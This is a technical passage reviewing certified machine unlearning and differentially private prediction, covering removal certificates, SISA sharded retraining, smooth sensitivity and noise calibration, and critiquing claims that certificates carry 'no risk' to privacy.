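Sosnin and colleagues suggest using removal certificates to keep a model online between deletion requests and the next retraining:

1. The company trains the model once and computes parameter limits that cover the removal of any n examples or fewer.
2. For each query, it checks whether the predicted label is certified stable.
3. It gives the certified answers as usual, as long as fewer than n deletion requests are waiting.
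4. Before the requests exceed the budget, it retrains without the deleted records and computes new limits.

If n is 50, the certificate covers the removal of any group of up to 50 people. So if 30 people have asked for deletion, a model retrained without them would give the same label. The company doesn't need to know in advance who will ask, and it can answer any number of certified queries, because the same retrained model would give all of those labels.

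Removal certificates allow larger budgets than privacy certificates. Wicker and colleagues found that budgets for removal were up to five times as large as those for a mixture of n removals and n insertions on retinal scans, and about twice as large on film reviews. Large networks still need very large batches. On a dataset of 5.5 million American Express credit card records, a four-layer network needed batches of over a million examples before the method could certify 95% of test predictions at a budget of 50.

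### Retraining shards and certified unlearning

The 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule and colleagues, introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the amount of retraining instead of postponing it. Like a partitioned ensemble, SISA trains a separate model on each shard. It trains each model one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. After a deletion request, only the model that used the record has to be retrained, starting from the parameters saved before the slice with that record. The retrained model has never used the record, so the guarantee covers its weights and scores as well as its labels.

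The affected model goes offline while it retrains, so enough simultaneous requests could stop the whole service. With 100 shards, it would take an average of about 520 requests for randomly chosen records to reach every shard. Wicker and colleagues propose giving each model removal certificates, so that it can still answer some queries while requests wait. If each certificate covers ten removals, every shard must receive at least 11 requests before all the models are offline, which takes about 2,100 random requests. In a partitioned ensemble, a wide lead in the vote can give similar protection without parameter limits. In the earlier 70-to-30 vote for "seven", no set of 19 deletions could change the label.

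SISA's guarantee assumes that people don't choose their deletions in response to the model's published outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to people who do, by assigning data to each shard independently. Removal certificates don't need this assumption for the labels they cover, because they hold whichever examples are removed, up to n of them.

Certified unlearning updates the existing model and limits how much the updated model's distribution can differ from a retrained model's. For any set of models, the probability that the updated model is in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model is, plus a small δ, and the same bound must hold with the two models swapped. (In this section, ε measures privacy or unlearning, not the size of a feature change.) If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution.

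*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes an early method of this kind, which Guo and colleagues developed for linear models. Training adds a random term to the loss. After a deletion, the method estimates how the best weights would change, applies that change to the model, and adds an upper bound on the resulting error to a running total. The random term hides small errors, but once the total passes a threshold, the method retrains the model from scratch. Guo and colleagues reported that updates were about 1,000 times faster than retraining, and that up to 10,000 updates were possible before retraining became necessary.

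Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can use up this error allowance much sooner by submitting slightly altered training data and then asking for its deletion. A removal certificate's budget is measured in requests instead of errors, so no choice of data can exhaust it in fewer than n requests. But unusual data can widen the parameter limits and reduce the number of queries the company can answer.

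In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) extend certified unlearning to networks with any loss function. Their method limits the size of the weights, then continues training on the remaining data, with random noise added at each step. They also note that a model trained with differential privacy needs no update after a deletion, although its guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records deleted, so an ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 1 for ten.

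### Does the proposal carry "no risk"?

Sosnin and colleagues write that a system with certificates for all its queries could stay online with "no risk to user data privacy" while the number of deletion requests remains below n. Their method's guarantee is narrower than "no risk" suggests, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't fit the standard definitions of unlearning.

The certificate covers only the predicted label. If a service also reports that a loan applicant has a 93% chance of repaying, that number may still depend on deleted records, even if every permitted retrained model would predict "repaid". The model's weights also depend on those records, so the company could not safely publish the model or share it with a partner. Marchant and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct training data from models and that the law requires companies to erase personal data "without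 undue delay". They cite draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that erasure may require retraining or deleting the model. A certificate that lets a company postpone retraining does not remove that obligation.

The certificate also assumes that retraining uses the same starting parameters and data order, so reshuffling the data could change the label. This matters less for privacy than for consistency, provided the company chose the order and starting parameters without looking at the data. If even one properly trained model that never used the deleted records gives the same label, those records were not needed to produce it.

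Refusals are a more serious problem, because whether a label is certified can depend on a deleted record. Suppose a decision tree's leaf has 60 votes for "approve" and 40 for "reject", and the budget is 19 removals. "Approve" would still win after any 19 removals, so the service answers. Without Alice's vote for "approve", the count would be 59 to 40, and 19 removals could produce a tie, so the service would refuse. Anyone who knows the other 99 records can therefore tell from an answer that the leaf includes Alice's record. This remains true after Alice asks for deletion, because the certificates still come from the old data. Tighter bounds would not help, because the example already uses the exact vote count.

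The company could send uncertified queries to a model retrained without the deleted records. Every answer would then match that model's, so the answers alone would reveal nothing about Alice. But the company wanted to postpone retraining. If those queries had to wait for the new model, the delay would reveal the same information as a refusal.

### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about any one record from a program's output. A randomised procedure R is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outputs O,

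P(R(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(R(D′) is in O) + δ

Sosnin and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if replacing one record in the first produces the second. A differential privacy guarantee is called pure when δ is zero. Under a pure guarantee with ε = 2, replacing one person's record can make an answer at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

Private training adds noise while the model learns, so the company can release the model itself. Private prediction instead leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to each answer. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the service adds a random number to the predicted label and answers 1 if the total exceeds 0.5.

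The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the prediction. *Global sensitivity* is the largest change in the prediction between any two neighbouring datasets, which is 1 for a label of 0 or 1. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε then gives pure differential privacy. The noise scale does not depend on the actual dataset, so a prediction far from the decision boundary receives as much noise as one close to it.

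*Local sensitivity* is the largest change that one substitution could make to the prediction from the actual dataset D. For many inputs it is zero, which might suggest adding no noise. But a neighbouring dataset could have a local sensitivity of 1 and require a lot of noise, so the amount of noise would reveal which dataset the company has. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, avoid this problem by also considering datasets further away:

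smooth sensitivity = the largest value of e^(−βn) × A(n) over all n

Here A(n) is the highest local sensitivity of any dataset within n substitutions of D, and β controls how quickly a dataset's weight falls with its distance from D. One substitution changes the smooth sensitivity by at most a factor of e^β, so the amount of noise is similar for neighbouring datasets.

### From a certificate to an amount of noise

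If a label is certified stable against n′ substitutions in the training set D, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn′). Any dataset fewer than n′ substitutions from D has only neighbours within n′ substitutions of D. These neighbours all give the same label, so the dataset's local sensitivity is zero. Datasets n′ or more substitutions from D can have a local sensitivity of 1, but the smooth sensitivity formula multiplies it by e^(−βn′) or less.

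Nissim and colleagues proved that Cauchy noise with a scale of 6/ε times the smooth sensitivity gives pure differential privacy if β is at most ε/6. For ε = 2 and β = 1/3, the scale is 3e^(−n′/3). The table shows how often each type of noise would reverse the predicted label.

| Type of noise | Smooth sensitivity is at most | Scale | Chance of reversing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, n′ = 3 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 36% |
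| Cauchy, n′ = 6 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Cauchy, n′ = 7 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 17% |
| Cauchy, n′ = 15 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| Laplace | Not used (global sensitivity is 1) | 0.50 | 18% |

Cauchy noise produces extreme values much more often than Laplace noise, so at n′ = 6 it reverses more labels despite its smaller scale. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, found that Cauchy noise can give the smaller error only if the smooth sensitivity is below about 0.117 times the global sensitivity. At ε = 2, that requires n′ to be at least 7.

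Laplace noise is also a weak baseline for two classes. A service can instead reverse the label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), a method called randomised response. At ε = 2, this reverses only 12% of labels and gives the same privacy guarantee as Laplace noise. A certificate would need to cover nine substitutions to do better.

Loose substitution bounds therefore reduce accuracy. If a label could withstand 15 substitutions but the interval method certified only three, the chance of a wrong answer would rise from 1.3% to 36%. The service could not switch to Laplace noise only for such labels, because that choice would depend on the data.

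### When the noise level can leak

An upper bound on the smooth sensitivity is safe to use for setting the noise only if the bound also changes slowly between neighbouring datasets. Otherwise, the noise level could reveal which dataset the company has.

With interval bounds and clipping, the certified n′ can fall by at most one between neighbouring datasets if the method tests every budget from 1 up to some maximum. The parameter limits for n substitutions from one dataset always lie inside the limits for n + 1 substitutions from its neighbour, because the extra substitution can account for the record that differs.

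Testing only some budgets can break the guarantee. If a method tests only budgets of 5 and 10, one dataset might pass at 10 while its neighbour, certifiable up to 9, passes only at 5. With β = 1/3, their noise scales would differ by a factor of 5.3, but the proof allows only 1.4. Ghitu and Wicker fill each gap with the sensitivity at the next larger tested budget. This never underestimates the sensitivity, but neighbouring datasets can still have noise scales that differ too much. A solver with a time limit could cause a similar problem if it finishes on one dataset but not on its neighbour.

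### Experiments with private predictions

Wicker and colleagues compared noise based on certificates with Laplace noise on three tasks:

- **Synthetic blobs.** The 3,000 points came from two round clusters. Close to the decision boundary, the bound on the smooth sensitivity was almost 1, so it was no better than global sensitivity. Further away, it fell exponentially. The bounds were looser when the clusters overlapped.
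- **Retinal scans.** A network trained on public scans learned to recognise drusen from 7,754 private ones. Its accuracy on drusen ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on the clipping limit κ. Lower limits made more predictions certifiable but reduced accuracy. For small budgets, the method certified well over 90% of the test predictions.
- **Film reviews.** A small network learned to separate positive from negative reviews, using features from the language model GPT-2. It reached almost 80% accuracy, and some predictions were certifiable at budgets of up to 50. Longer training weakened the certificates. Each run took 55 seconds, compared with 25 for ordinary training.

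Sosnin and colleagues reproduce these results and report that accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than Laplace noise needed. The improvement was largest for well-separated blobs and for the large set of film reviews.

These results may be too favourable. Wicker and colleagues' older formula bounds the smooth sensitivity by e^(−2βk), where k is the smallest budget without a certificate, whereas Sosnin and colleagues use e^(−βn′) in *Abstract Gradient Training*. If a label is certified against three substitutions and β is 1/3, the older formula gives 0.07 and the newer one gives 0.37. The local sensitivity argument supports only the larger value. Counting each substitution as a removal and an insertion would not justify the factor of two in the exponent, because a certificate for k removals and k insertions does not cover 2k removals. Noise based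 on the older formula would be too small for the stated ε. Wicker and colleagues also recommend testing only a few budgets, which can cause the jumps described above.

Each private prediction also adds to the total privacy loss. By the simplest accounting, 100 predictions with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10. A company can give any number of certified answers about deletion without weakening the guarantee on the labels, but it must limit the number of private predictions or accept weaker privacy.

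Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to numeric predictions, which may have no maximum and therefore no finite global sensitivity. The certified range of the prediction still gives a finite amount of noise. They also found that tighter bounds reduce the error. In a linear regression trained for 16 steps, solving all the steps as one optimisation problem instead of using intervals reduced the bound on the smooth sensitivity from about 0.25 to 0.015 and made the error four to six times smaller.

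Other private methods often did better. On California house prices, with ε = 1 and pure privacy, the certified method's error was 4.5 times lower than with noise based on global sensitivity, but averaging models trained on separate parts of the data and adding noise to the average was even more accurate. Ghitu and Wicker also added certified noise to the trained weights, so that a company could release the model. This worked best for models with few parameters, because the noise grows with the number of parameters. On handwritten digits and film reviews, well-tuned private training was more accurate.

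### Why removal certificates cannot replace substitution

Removal certificates cover only records already in the dataset. Differential privacy also has to allow for records that are not in it, so these certificates alone cannot be used to set the noise, even though they often cover larger budgets and using them would seem to improve accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example, and all 1,000 training examples are labelled "yes". No removal can change a prediction as long as one example remains, so the certified radius for removal is 999. At ε = 2, noise based on that radius would be practically zero, and the service would always answer "yes". Replacing one record with a "no" example identical to the query changes the prediction to "no". One removal can reverse that prediction, so the service would add Cauchy noise with a scale of 3 and answer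 "no" about 55% of the time. Anyone who received a single "no" could therefore be almost certain that the company has the dataset with the "no" example.

Some definitions of differential privacy use additions and removals instead of substitutions. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the add-or-remove definition as the usual choice when the size of the dataset is secret, and the replace-one definition as standard when the size is public. Removal certificates are not enough for either, since the first also allows additions and the second involves replacements.

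The noise depends on whether the guarantee uses the add-or-remove or the replace-one definition. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes replace-one guarantees as typically twice as strong. The partitioned ensemble with a certified radius of 20 could withstand 20 additions and removals but only 10 replacements. With ε = 2, the Cauchy scale would be about 0.004 under add-or-remove and 0.11 under replace-one.

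The smaller noise gives weaker protection. If everyone knows that Alice was a hospital patient, the secret is her diagnosis, and changing a diagnosis replaces a record instead of adding or removing one. *Beyond Membership* tested this difference with records designed to reveal as much as possible about the training data. The measured leakage could exceed the limit calculated for additions and removals, but it closely followed the limit for replacements. A company that reports only the add-or-remove figure therefore overstates how well it protects labels and other personal details.
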